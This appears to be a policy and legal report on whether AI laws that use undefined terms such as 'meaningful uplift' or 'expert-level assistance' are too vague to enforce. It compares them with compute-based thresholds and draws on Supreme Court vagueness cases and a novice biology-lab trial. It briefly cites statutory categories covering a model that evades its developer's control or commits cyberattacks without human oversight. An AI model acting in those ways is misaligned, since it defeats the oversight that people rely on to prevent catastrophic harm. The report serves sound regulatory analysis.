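# Vagueness objections to qualitative standards for AI misuse uplift

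## What misuse uplift is and which laws turn on it

Misuse uplift is how much more able a person is to cause harm with an AI model than without it. AI companies began using the idea in their safety policies in 2023, mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for cyberattacks. Since 2025, American legislators have written laws and bills based on similar concepts. Nearly all of these texts describe the amount of help that matters in words such as "meaningful", "material" or "expert-level", and give no figure. The vagueness objection is that developers cannot tell from such words whether a model gives that much help, and that courts should therefore refuse to enforce these standards.

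Suppose a man wants to get into his neighbour's locked shed. With free online videos and a cheap set of picks, he has perhaps a one in ten chance of succeeding in an evening. With a locksmith on the phone, his chance rises to four in ten. The locksmith's uplift is the difference, thirty percentage points. A practised burglar who would have succeeded nine times in ten anyway gains almost nothing from the same advice.

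Written out, with harm measured as a probability:

uplift = P(harm, with the model and the baseline) − P(harm, with the baseline alone)

The baseline is the tools and information that one assumes the user has without the model. The amount of uplift therefore depends on who the user is and what counts as already available, as well as on how uplift is measured. The locksmith's call multiplied the man's chance by four. A model that raised a novice's chance of building a working weapon from one in 100,000 to four in 100,000 would also multiply it by four, but would add only three chances in 100,000. If the weapon would kill a million people, that increase would mean thirty more expected deaths per attempt. Whether this uplift is "meaningful" depends on whether one looks at the ratio, the difference or the expected harm, and the word does not specify which to use.

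### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long distinguished rules from standards. A speed limit of 55 is a rule because the legislature sets the limit in advance, and a driver needs only a sign and a speedometer to follow it. "Drive reasonably" is a standard because a judge or jury decides afterwards what it required on that road in that weather. Driving at 56 on an empty motorway breaks the rule but probably not the standard, while driving at 50 in thick fog obeys the rule but is probably unreasonable.

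A numeric rule for AI is a legal test that uses a number fixed in advance, such as the amount of computing power used in training or a score on a named evaluation. A qualitative uplift standard is a legal test that describes the forbidden or regulated amount of uplift in words alone.

In the United States, the void-for-vagueness doctrine limits how vague a legal standard may be. A law is void if it fails to give fair notice, meaning that the people it regulates cannot tell beforehand what it requires, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. The doctrine protects people who would have obeyed the law had they known how, and it prevents police, prosecutors and juries from deciding for themselves what counts as an offence.

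EU law has a general principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear, precise and foreseeable in their effects so that people and firms can plan their conduct. EU courts can apply it to the EU's own legislation as well as to national measures.

### California's definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025, and much of the later American drafting borrows from it. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". The definition, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, stacks several conditions on top of each other:

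- There must be a "foreseeable and material risk".
- The risk must be that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster.
- The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident.
- In that incident the model must be doing something on a short list. The first item is giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

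The other items on the list concern what a model does by itself: committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user. Help to a human attacker falls under the first item on the list.

Besides the thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars, the scheme defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A company can check its training compute and revenue against these figures. The part on assistance has no comparable figure. The section defines twelve terms, including "property", but it does not define "expert-level assistance".

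The casualty and damage figures are also less firm than they look, because the developer has to apply them to a forecast. Before any harm occurs, it must decide whether the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is "material", and the statute attaches no probability to that word. One developer might set the threshold at a one in a thousand chance and another at one in a hundred, and both could defend the choice.

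"Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help, while uplift is the difference the help makes. A beginner may gain far more from merely competent advice than a professor of virology gains from expert-level advice. Two other phrases do address this difference. "Materially contribute" requires the model to have played some real part in the harm, and an exclusion removes risks from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" without a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). The legislature added the exclusion as one of several changes to the bill to answer opponents, and at the same time folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk".

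That exclusion is a partial baseline. Under it, information from libraries and the open web counts as something the user already had, but information from a rival company's chatbot does not. The exclusion also applies only to information. A model that combines scattered public facts into a plan and corrects the user's mistakes along the way provides something that no single public source does. It is unclear from the text whether the exclusion covers that kind of help.

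### New York, Illinois and the federal bills

New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), summarized the version the legislature first passed as requiring developers to "avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks". The ban on release would have depended on how "unreasonable" was interpreted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version dropped the ban and adopted most of California's scheme and vocabulary. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that both state laws require the deaths or damage to arise from a "single incident".

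Illinois followed with SB 315. All three states have legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds a similar core in American and foreign measures, with four recurring elements: a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of dangerous capabilities and steps to reduce the risk. The rest of such a law depends on the assessment, in which a developer has to decide how much help with misuse is too much.

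In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was among the sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23. The bill copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the thresholds of 50 people and one billion dollars. However, it replaces "expert-level" assistance with "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the weapons covered.

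This replaces a test of quality with a test of availability. The new test is in one way closer to uplift, since help that anyone can already get adds nothing. But the phrase sets no minimum level of help. A trivial hint satisfies it if nobody has published the hint, so "materially contribute" is the only wording left to distinguish trivial help from serious help. The new phrase also leaves unclear whether help from other AI models counts as publicly available. The bill keeps California's exclusion for public information, which expressly disregards what other foundation models can supply, but the clause on assistance has no such wording. If a competitor's free model gives the same help, a developer could argue that the assistance is publicly available and that its own model poses no catastrophic risk of this kind.

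Trahan has since revised the bill. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the proposals' common structure as a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a government power to block dangerous models.

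The proposals differ in who decides whether a model is dangerous. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet safety standards set by the government. Under that draft, developers would learn what the law requires more from the agency's standards than from an adjective in the statute, so the law's clarity would depend on how the agency writes those standards. In the announcement of the bill's outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy promised companies "clear rules", while Jacobs used the language of a standard when she described an emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

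European wording on uplift is also qualitative. The EU AI Act refers to "systemic risk", and the Code of Practice that elaborates on the term counts "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" as part of that risk.

### Where "meaningful uplift" comes from

Neither California's definition nor the one in the July FRONTIER bill contains the word "uplift". The word and the habit of qualifying it with "meaningful" or "significant" come mostly from frontier frameworks, the policies in which developers set out how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The 2025 editions from the three best-known developers show the pattern.

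OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 has a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy biological or chemical weapons, and a higher threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets its threshold at uplift to actors with low to medium resources, in reference scenarios, that results in additional expected harm at a severe scale.

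These thresholds are more specific than the statutes in some respects. All three identify a kind of user, which "expert-level assistance" does not. OpenAI also measures uplift against a 2021 baseline, so a model's uplift doesn't shrink because other chatbots can now do the same thing. California's exclusion has roughly the same effect because it disregards other foundation models. Google DeepMind's version comes closest to choosing a measure, since expected harm combines probability with scale. None of the three puts a figure on the threshold itself, so each company judges for itself what counts as "meaningful", "significantly" or "severe".

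That is unremarkable in a voluntary policy, but SB 53 makes it a legal matter by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If a developer violates its own framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

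Suppose a company's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that would "significantly help" a novice to build a biological weapon. The company tests a new model and finds that novices do somewhat better with it on laboratory planning tasks. It decides that the gain is not significant and releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. The Attorney General reads the same results and concludes that the gain was significant. A court would then have to interpret "significantly," a word chosen by the company rather than the legislature. If the court agrees with the Attorney General, the company has failed to comply with its framework.

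This complicates the vagueness objection. A company that finds "significantly" too uncertain can replace it with a test score in its next edition, whereas most regulated firms cannot rewrite the laws that bind them. If the change is material, the company must publish its reasons within 30 days. But a vague promise is harder to break, so the duty to comply gives a cautious company some reason to keep such words. No California agency is responsible for defining them. The state's technology department reviews each year whether certain definitions need updating and reports to the legislature. ARI criticises this arrangement for lacking "updateability".

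### What the wording triggers

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the consequences for a developer who guesses wrong. Under California's SB 53, the developer faces a fine, and no finding about expert-level assistance blocks a release. Large developers must publish their frameworks and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the category that covers help to an attacker is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". That reporting duty therefore arises only after the harm has happened, when the remaining question is whether the model contributed materially to it. The amended New York act is similar, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

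The July version of the FRONTIER Act made far more depend on the same kind of wording. Its basic duties resembled California's. Developers had to publish a framework, comply with it, and report incidents. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had "substantially complied". Fines ran up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counted separately, so a month-long disagreement about one threshold could cost $30 million. The bill punished misleading statements in a developer's reports only if the developer made them knowingly, and it excused statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it had no matching excuse for a developer that misjudged its own threshold.

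Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defined this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This second standard has no common unit for comparing benefits with risk.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the most severe measure, the emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". That term means a present or impending catastrophic risk, so it includes the clause on assistance that is not publicly available. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would lapse after 45 days. A final order would last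 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary carried the burden of justifying the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Violations carried fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations were crimes.

The heaviest penalties in that bill therefore came after an official had told the developer what to stop doing. Each order had to state its basis, the restrictions it imposed and the conditions for lifting it. A company that defied an order could hardly claim that it did not know what the law required, though it could still object that the Secretary had too much discretion over when to issue one. Developers received no such warning before the bill's smaller fines.

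| Text | Status in December 2026 | What the risk wording can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework and duty to follow it; incident reports; fines up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted | Similar duties; fines up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Duties on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting |
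| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Since revised | Similar duties plus audits; fines up to $1 million per violation per day; suspension of a model, backed by fines up to $10 million per day and criminal liability |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Outside verification; government power to block a model; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Approval required before release; outside verification |
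| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing before deployment; power to block release; civil penalties; liability to third parties |

The newer federal proposals move the decision earlier. Under MONITOR, the developer would learn the regulator's view before release, so it would run little risk of a surprise fine for releasing the model. It would instead risk a refusal on grounds it might not have been able to predict when it paid for training. The SAFE AI draft creates both risks because it includes advance testing and civil penalties. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft's liability provision, developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This covers the model's own conduct rather than the help it gives a human attacker.

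The proposals also differ in how they would affect state laws. The July FRONTIER bill would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting obligations for catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the bill's targets. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. If one of them passes, a developer could have to apply a federal test of dangerous assistance, California's "expert-level" test, and the qualitative standard in its own framework.

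## The case that undefined uplift terms are too vague to enforce

To apply a law about "meaningful uplift" to a model, a developer has to decide whose ability might increase, what those people could already use, which task to test them on, how large an increase counts, and how likely the increase is to lead to real harm. The strongest form of the vagueness objection is that a developer cannot know how to comply with a statute that leaves all five questions open. An Attorney General can answer them differently after the model is released, and a court would have no statutory text for deciding between the two.

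### What "meaningful uplift" leaves open

Whether a model provides uplift can depend on the user. One model might turn a complete beginner into a passable technician but teach a virologist nothing, while another might save the virologist six months but give the beginner too much detail to follow.

Suppose a company compares its new model against three baselines by giving novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. Of the novices who work unaided, 10% complete the task, compared with 15% of those using a search engine, 22% of those using an older public model, and 24% of those using the new model.

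| Baseline | Success with the baseline alone | Success with the new model | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10% | 24% | 14 | 2.4 |
| Search engine | 15% | 24% | 9 | 1.6 |
| Older public model | 22% | 24% | 2 | 1.1 |

A state lawyer and the company could agree on every measurement and still describe the result differently. The lawyer could truthfully tell a court that the model more than doubled the novices' success rate, and the company could truthfully reply that it added two percentage points to what anyone could already achieve.

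A law that refers only to "meaningful uplift" gives no basis for choosing one row over another. Some existing texts are slightly more specific. California's exclusion for public information suggests using the search engine as the baseline, as does OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021. The July FRONTIER bill's phrase "assistance that is not publicly available" might suggest the last row, if help from a rival's free model counts as public. On that reading, the same model's test results would count as a gain of nine points under California law and perhaps two under the federal bill.

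If regulators compare each new model with the best older one, as in the last row, ten successive releases could each add two points without any of them looking meaningful. Together they would have taken novices from 22% to 42%.

Even with an agreed baseline, people can disagree about which task matters. Suppose everyone accepts the search engine as the baseline, so the model raises a novice's chance of success on the test task from 15% to 24%. Building a weapon takes more than one step. If it took four independent steps, each as hard as the test task, the novice's chance of completing all four would rise from 0.15⁴ (about 1 in 2,000) with the search engine to 0.24⁴ (about 1 in 300) with the model. That gain is less than 0.3 percentage points, which sounds trivial, but the chance of success is 6.6 times as high, compared with 1.6 times for the single task.

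The company still has to decide how big a gain is too big, and whether to measure it in points or as a ratio. It then has to connect the gain to actual harm, which depends on how many people would try and whether they could get the materials without attracting police attention. A laboratory test with volunteers measures neither. A nine-point gain on a task that nobody with bad intentions will attempt may matter less than a one-point gain on a task that several groups are working on.

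Both parts of the vagueness doctrine apply here. The company lacks fair notice because it could run a careful evaluation, publish the results and still not know whether it had broken the law. The wording also invites arbitrary enforcement, because officials can use the top row of the table if they want to fine the company or the bottom row if they want to leave it alone, without misreading the statute in either case.

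### *Johnson* and the imagined crime

The best authority for the objection is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson was a felon who pleaded guilty to possessing a gun. Federal law normally punished that with up to ten years in prison, but the Armed Career Criminal Act raised the sentence to between fifteen years and life for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or serious drug offence. The Act counted burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies, along with any other crime whose conduct "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another", a provision known as the residual clause. The government argued that this clause covered one of Johnson's earlier convictions, for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

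The Court's earlier decisions required judges to follow the categorical approach, which meant imagining how the "ordinary case" of the crime would unfold and deciding whether it was risky enough. Judges could not consider what Johnson had done with the shotgun.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six justices, found two uncertainties in this exercise. The first was how to estimate the risk. In an earlier case about attempted burglary, the majority had pictured a homeowner giving chase and a violent encounter, while Scalia, in dissent, had pictured an occupant shouting "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running away. The clause gave judges no way to choose between the two accounts. The second was how much risk counted as "serious". The four crimes named in the clause were little help, because the risk of burglary, for example, depends on whether the burglar enters an occupied house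 at night or an empty one by day. Scalia allowed that each uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but held that together they made the clause void.

The government had argued that the clause could not be hopelessly vague because some crimes plainly fell within it. Scalia answered that the Court had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would obviously have violated it. Critics can use the same reasoning to argue that a state could not save an uplift standard merely by pointing to a clear violation, such as a model that gives any stranger a complete, working plan for a weapon.

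Scalia also treated the clause's history as evidence of vagueness. The Court had tried to interpret it in four cases since 2007. In one it compared the crime with the most similar listed crime, in another it asked whether the conduct was "purposeful, violent, and aggressive", and in the other two it turned to statistics. None of these tests worked for the next crime. Lower courts had split too. Scalia accepted that even clear laws produce close cases, but he gave more weight to the courts' "pervasive disagreement about the nature of the inquiry". For example, some judges assessing conspiracy considered only the danger in the act of agreeing, while others added the chance that the conspirators would carry out the plan.

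The U.S. Supreme Court has since applied this reasoning to two more statutes. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the government wanted to deport a lawful permanent resident after two burglary convictions. The law defined a "crime of violence" partly as a felony that "by its nature" carries a substantial risk of physical force. The Court struck down the clause, and Justice Elena Kagan's opinion found the same combination of an imagined ordinary case and an unclear level of risk. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought burglary was an easy example of a violent crime, but Kagan pointed out in a footnote that only about 7% of burglaries involve violence. *Dimaya* extended the reasoning from prison sentences to a civil proceeding, although four of the five justices in the majority relied on how severe a penalty deportation is.

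In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Davis* (2019), two men had robbed several petrol stations and received extra prison terms under a clause that covered using a gun in a "crime of violence". The government conceded that the clause was unconstitutional if it required judges to imagine an ordinary case of the crime, but asked the Court to apply it to what the defendants had actually done. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that this reading would cure the vagueness, but concluded that the text did not allow it. "A vague law is no law at all," he wrote, and the remedy was for Congress to try again. He also doubted that judges could rescue a vague criminal statute by choosing a reading that widened its reach. A court may therefore be unwilling to supply a missing baseline, at least where doing so would extend criminal liability.

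A judge applying the residual clause had to imagine an ordinary burglar, and a developer applying an uplift standard similarly has to imagine an ordinary attacker. The developer must decide whether this attacker is a lonely teenager or a chemist with a grievance, and whether he gives up when the first experiment fails or asks the model what went wrong. After estimating whether he would succeed, the developer must decide whether the risk is "material". The standard therefore leaves uncertain both how to estimate risk and how much risk is too much, the combination that the Court condemned in *Johnson*.

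Johnson's possession of a shotgun makes the comparison closer. The Court could not tell whether the clause covered only the danger that the gun might go off by accident, or also the chance that its owner would later use it in a crime. Scalia asked, "But how remote is too remote?" Thomas, who would have ruled for Johnson without striking down the clause, thought possession was too remote from injury because the shotgun threatens nobody until its owner decides to do something more. Likewise, a released model contributes to a weapon only if somebody later decides to build one. The words "materially contribute" make clear that California's law covers some harms that depend on another person's choice, but they don't specify how many such choices may come between the model and the harm.

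### Whether an uplift finding concerns real or imagined conduct

Scalia's opinion also contains the main answer to this argument. Dozens of federal and state criminal laws use phrases such as "substantial risk" or "unreasonable risk", and the government had warned that striking down the residual clause would endanger all of them. Scalia replied that the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply "a qualitative standard such as 'substantial risk' to real-world conduct". The problem was applying such a standard to a version of the crime that a judge had imagined. Kagan repeated the point in *Dimaya*, where she wrote that a "non-numeric standard" is not a problem by itself. The headline of SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2015) raised the question of whether the categorical approach was the real problem, and *Dimaya* and *Davis* largely confirmed that it was.

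Scalia had a lesser complaint about the clause's list of examples. In an earlier dissent, he had written that "shades of red" is clear enough alone but becomes confusing at the end of a list that includes navy blue. California's list of what a model must be doing avoids this problem. It is closed, so nobody has to decide whether something unlisted is similar enough to count.

Anyone who cites these three cases against an uplift standard therefore has to show that a finding made before release is about something imagined, and in several ways it is not. The finding concerns a particular model that the company has built and tested, and the company itself releases the model on a known date with known safeguards. The categorical approach required judges to ignore facts of this kind, but they are the main evidence under an uplift standard.

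A law that requires a forecast can still apply to real conduct. A man who drives past a school at 90 miles an hour creates a substantial risk even if he hits nobody. To convict him of endangerment, a jury has to think about children who might have stepped into the road. Such laws are common, and *Johnson* does not invalidate them.

But the jury in the driver's case knows the road, the speed and the time of day, and has to imagine only the last few seconds. A developer may know its model as well as the jury knows the car, but it has to imagine nearly everything else. It has no actual attacker to examine, and the table above shows how much the answer changes with a single assumption about him. In having to imagine so much, the developer's task does resemble that of the ordinary burglary.

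On balance, a pre-release uplift finding is a judgment about real facts rather than an imagined case. Evidence about the actual product can show that the finding was wrong, whereas evidence about Johnson's own shotgun could not have settled anything about the ordinary case. These cases would not void an uplift standard by themselves. Some provisions also require a developer to imagine more than others. California's duty to report harm from a catastrophic risk arises only after the harm, when investigators have a real attacker and perhaps his chat history. Forecasting whether a risk is "material" comes much closer to what the residual clause required, especially where the text names no kind of user.

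The objectors can still use Scalia's distinction between vagueness and ordinary difficulty. If competent people share the same data but disagree about which fact the law refers to, more data will not settle the disagreement. A trial published in February 2026 can be used to check whether uplift standards have this problem.

### One trial and two readings

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

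For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day, without instruction, on five tasks. They practised measuring small volumes with a pipette, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured a quantity of RNA. The middle three tasks represent the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the researchers had registered completion of all three in advance as the main outcome. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

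AI access made no visible difference to how many people completed the core sequence. Four people with access completed it (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Results on the separate tasks were more mixed.

| Outcome | Difference with AI access, in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| Pipetting | +4.2 | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | +13.6 | 1.25 |
| DNA assembly | −2.8 | 0.85 |
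| Virus production | +6.3 | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | +3.8 | 1.58 |

None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Among people who attended nearly every session, the AI group's higher success rate in cell culture was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling, though the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them.

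If these were a company's own results for a model it wanted to release in California, the company could say that the model gives no uplift, because people who had it were no more likely to complete the work that produces a virus. The Attorney General could say that it gives some, because those people got further at almost every stage and might have finished with more time. Both could quote Hong and colleagues, who conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, but also that getting further through a procedure would be "meaningful even without final success".

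Part of this disagreement is about facts. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and with the much lower rates they got, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A larger trial would narrow the range. But even if a trial a hundred times larger produced the same percentages, the company would still point to completed sequences and the Attorney General to completed steps, and "materially contribute" would not establish which measure is right. This dispute is much closer to the disagreement that worried Scalia than to an ordinary close case.

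To run the trial, the researchers had to fill three of the five gaps themselves. They chose novices as the users. Their baseline was the internet with AI tools blocked, which was a strong one, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. They would have needed a third group to compare the new models with older ones. They also chose the tasks and what counted as success at each. After the participants had finished, but before anyone analysing the results knew who was in which group, they cut the required quantity of virus to a fifth of the original figure. They left the other two gaps open. They set no threshold for meaningful uplift and remarked on the "absence of consensus" about one. The trial also left the likelihood of real harm largely untested, because every participant had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

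They also turned off the safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer would have got from them. The models date from mid-2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026, but the difficulty of deciding what to measure is the same for both.

This supports a narrower claim than the objectors sometimes need. The trial is good evidence that the term "meaningful uplift" is incomplete. It is also evidence that people can define part of it, since one research team specified a user, a baseline and a set of tasks, and registered its main outcome in advance. A legislature could do the same, though it would still have to decide how large an increase counts and how likely the harm must be. The objection is strongest against statutes that settle none of these questions.

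### Critics of missing definitions

Some critics make the complaint without a constitutional argument. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation that would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before release. Khan (2026), at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and found that it never defines its central term, "severe risk". The evaluations, whistleblower protections and liability for serious harm all depend on that term.

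Unclear wording can hurt employees as well as developers. Under the whistleblower provision, an employee who reports a "severe risk" and loses her job would have to persuade a court that the risk was severe. Khan argues that the blueprint's categories are too imprecise for a retaliation case. A cautious employee might then keep quiet, for the same reason that a cautious company might hold back a lawful model.

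Khan also doubts that the definitions will arrive soon. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition. The blueprint's term "critical safety incident" could lead to a similar dispute. Khan sees an underlying measurement problem, because evaluators have no agreed way to test for dangerous capability even in chemistry and biology. The blueprint would have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop evaluation methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan warns that a neutral statute that relies on benchmarks written by industry is in effect an industry regime.

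People who write policy proposals normally leave definitions to those who draft the bill. Khan acknowledges that California's law is already in force with its own definitions. The criticism is about whether the scheme would work, and a scheme can work badly without being void for vagueness. Still, OpenAI left "severe risk" undefined in its proposal to Congress, although its Preparedness Framework had already specified a user and a baseline.

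## The case for fixed numeric rules

Supporters of numeric rules accept much of the vagueness objection and propose a numeric threshold to fix it. A developer that can measure its model against a threshold knows before release whether the law applies. The threshold also binds the Attorney General, who cannot fine a company for a model that falls below it, even if the model has alarmed the public. Two companies with the same measurement get the same treatment, whichever official reads their files. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers who advise technology companies, write in *Beyond FLOPs* that a multi-part qualitative test "would create too much uncertainty and chill innovation".

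Any numeric threshold looks arbitrary at its edge. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments written at the think tank Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) point out that nobody can justify a speed limit of 65 rather than 66, but governments set speed limits anyway. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured.

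The quality of the compromise depends on which measure the legislature chooses. It could use the computing power used to train a model, the model's score on a named test, or the uplift found in a trial with people. Compute is the easiest to measure but the least informative about misuse. The law is meant to address uplift, which takes the longest to measure.

### Counting compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetical operations that computers perform to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's line is 10^26. A developer can work out its total from the design of the model or from the hardware:

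compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

compute ≈ chips × running time × operations per second per chip

Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If 16,000 chips trained the model in 60 days, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the hardware method gives 3.3 × 10^25. Both estimates put the model over the European threshold and well under the Californian one.

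In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. They suggest that regulators require both figures and allow a margin of error. A factor of two would not move the model above across the threshold, but it could put a model near 10^26 on either side. Arnold and Bernardo answer that models usually differ by orders of magnitude, so most developers will know which side their models fall on.

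The developer counts the compute used to train a model, and the regulator has to check the count. Cloud companies hold records that would help, although about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe and hard for the Commission to reach. A regulator could also investigate any model that performs suspiciously well for its reported compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can normally tell, one to three weeks before the final training run begins, that a model will cross the compute threshold. Uplift cannot be tested that early because the model does not exist yet.

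"Compute used for training" still needs a definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should count the operations another model used to write the training data, or those lost when a run crashed and restarted from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning after release, ordinary use might count as training too. Legislators can settle each of these points, but two states with the same 10^26 threshold might settle them differently, and then one would regulate a model that the other did not. This uncertainty is much smaller than that about "meaningful uplift", since a regulator can resolve it with a page of accounting guidance.

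### What the count leaves out

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. A regulator who knows only that a model took 10^26 operations to train cannot tell whether it can help a novice grow a virus. To judge that from compute, the regulator has to assume that models with more training compute are more capable and that more capable models are more dangerous.

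The first assumption has weakened. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about two years at the slowest of these rates, or in about seven months at the fastest.

Developers can also shift computation from training to inference, when the model answers questions. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gave better answers the longer it reasoned. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 training operations, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, yet it beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations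 if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length and try many answers. None of the threshold regimes surveyed in that paper attaches any duty to inference.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes to repair this by combining both kinds of compute in one measure, a weighted sum of their logarithms:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

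Someone would have to choose the weights a and b. A harder problem is that users decide how long a model reasons, and the developer cannot limit this after an open-weight release. The developer could calculate the score before release only by assuming how people will run the model. Erben and colleagues count inference toward their threshold only when it is part of training, so they exclude inference by downstream users.

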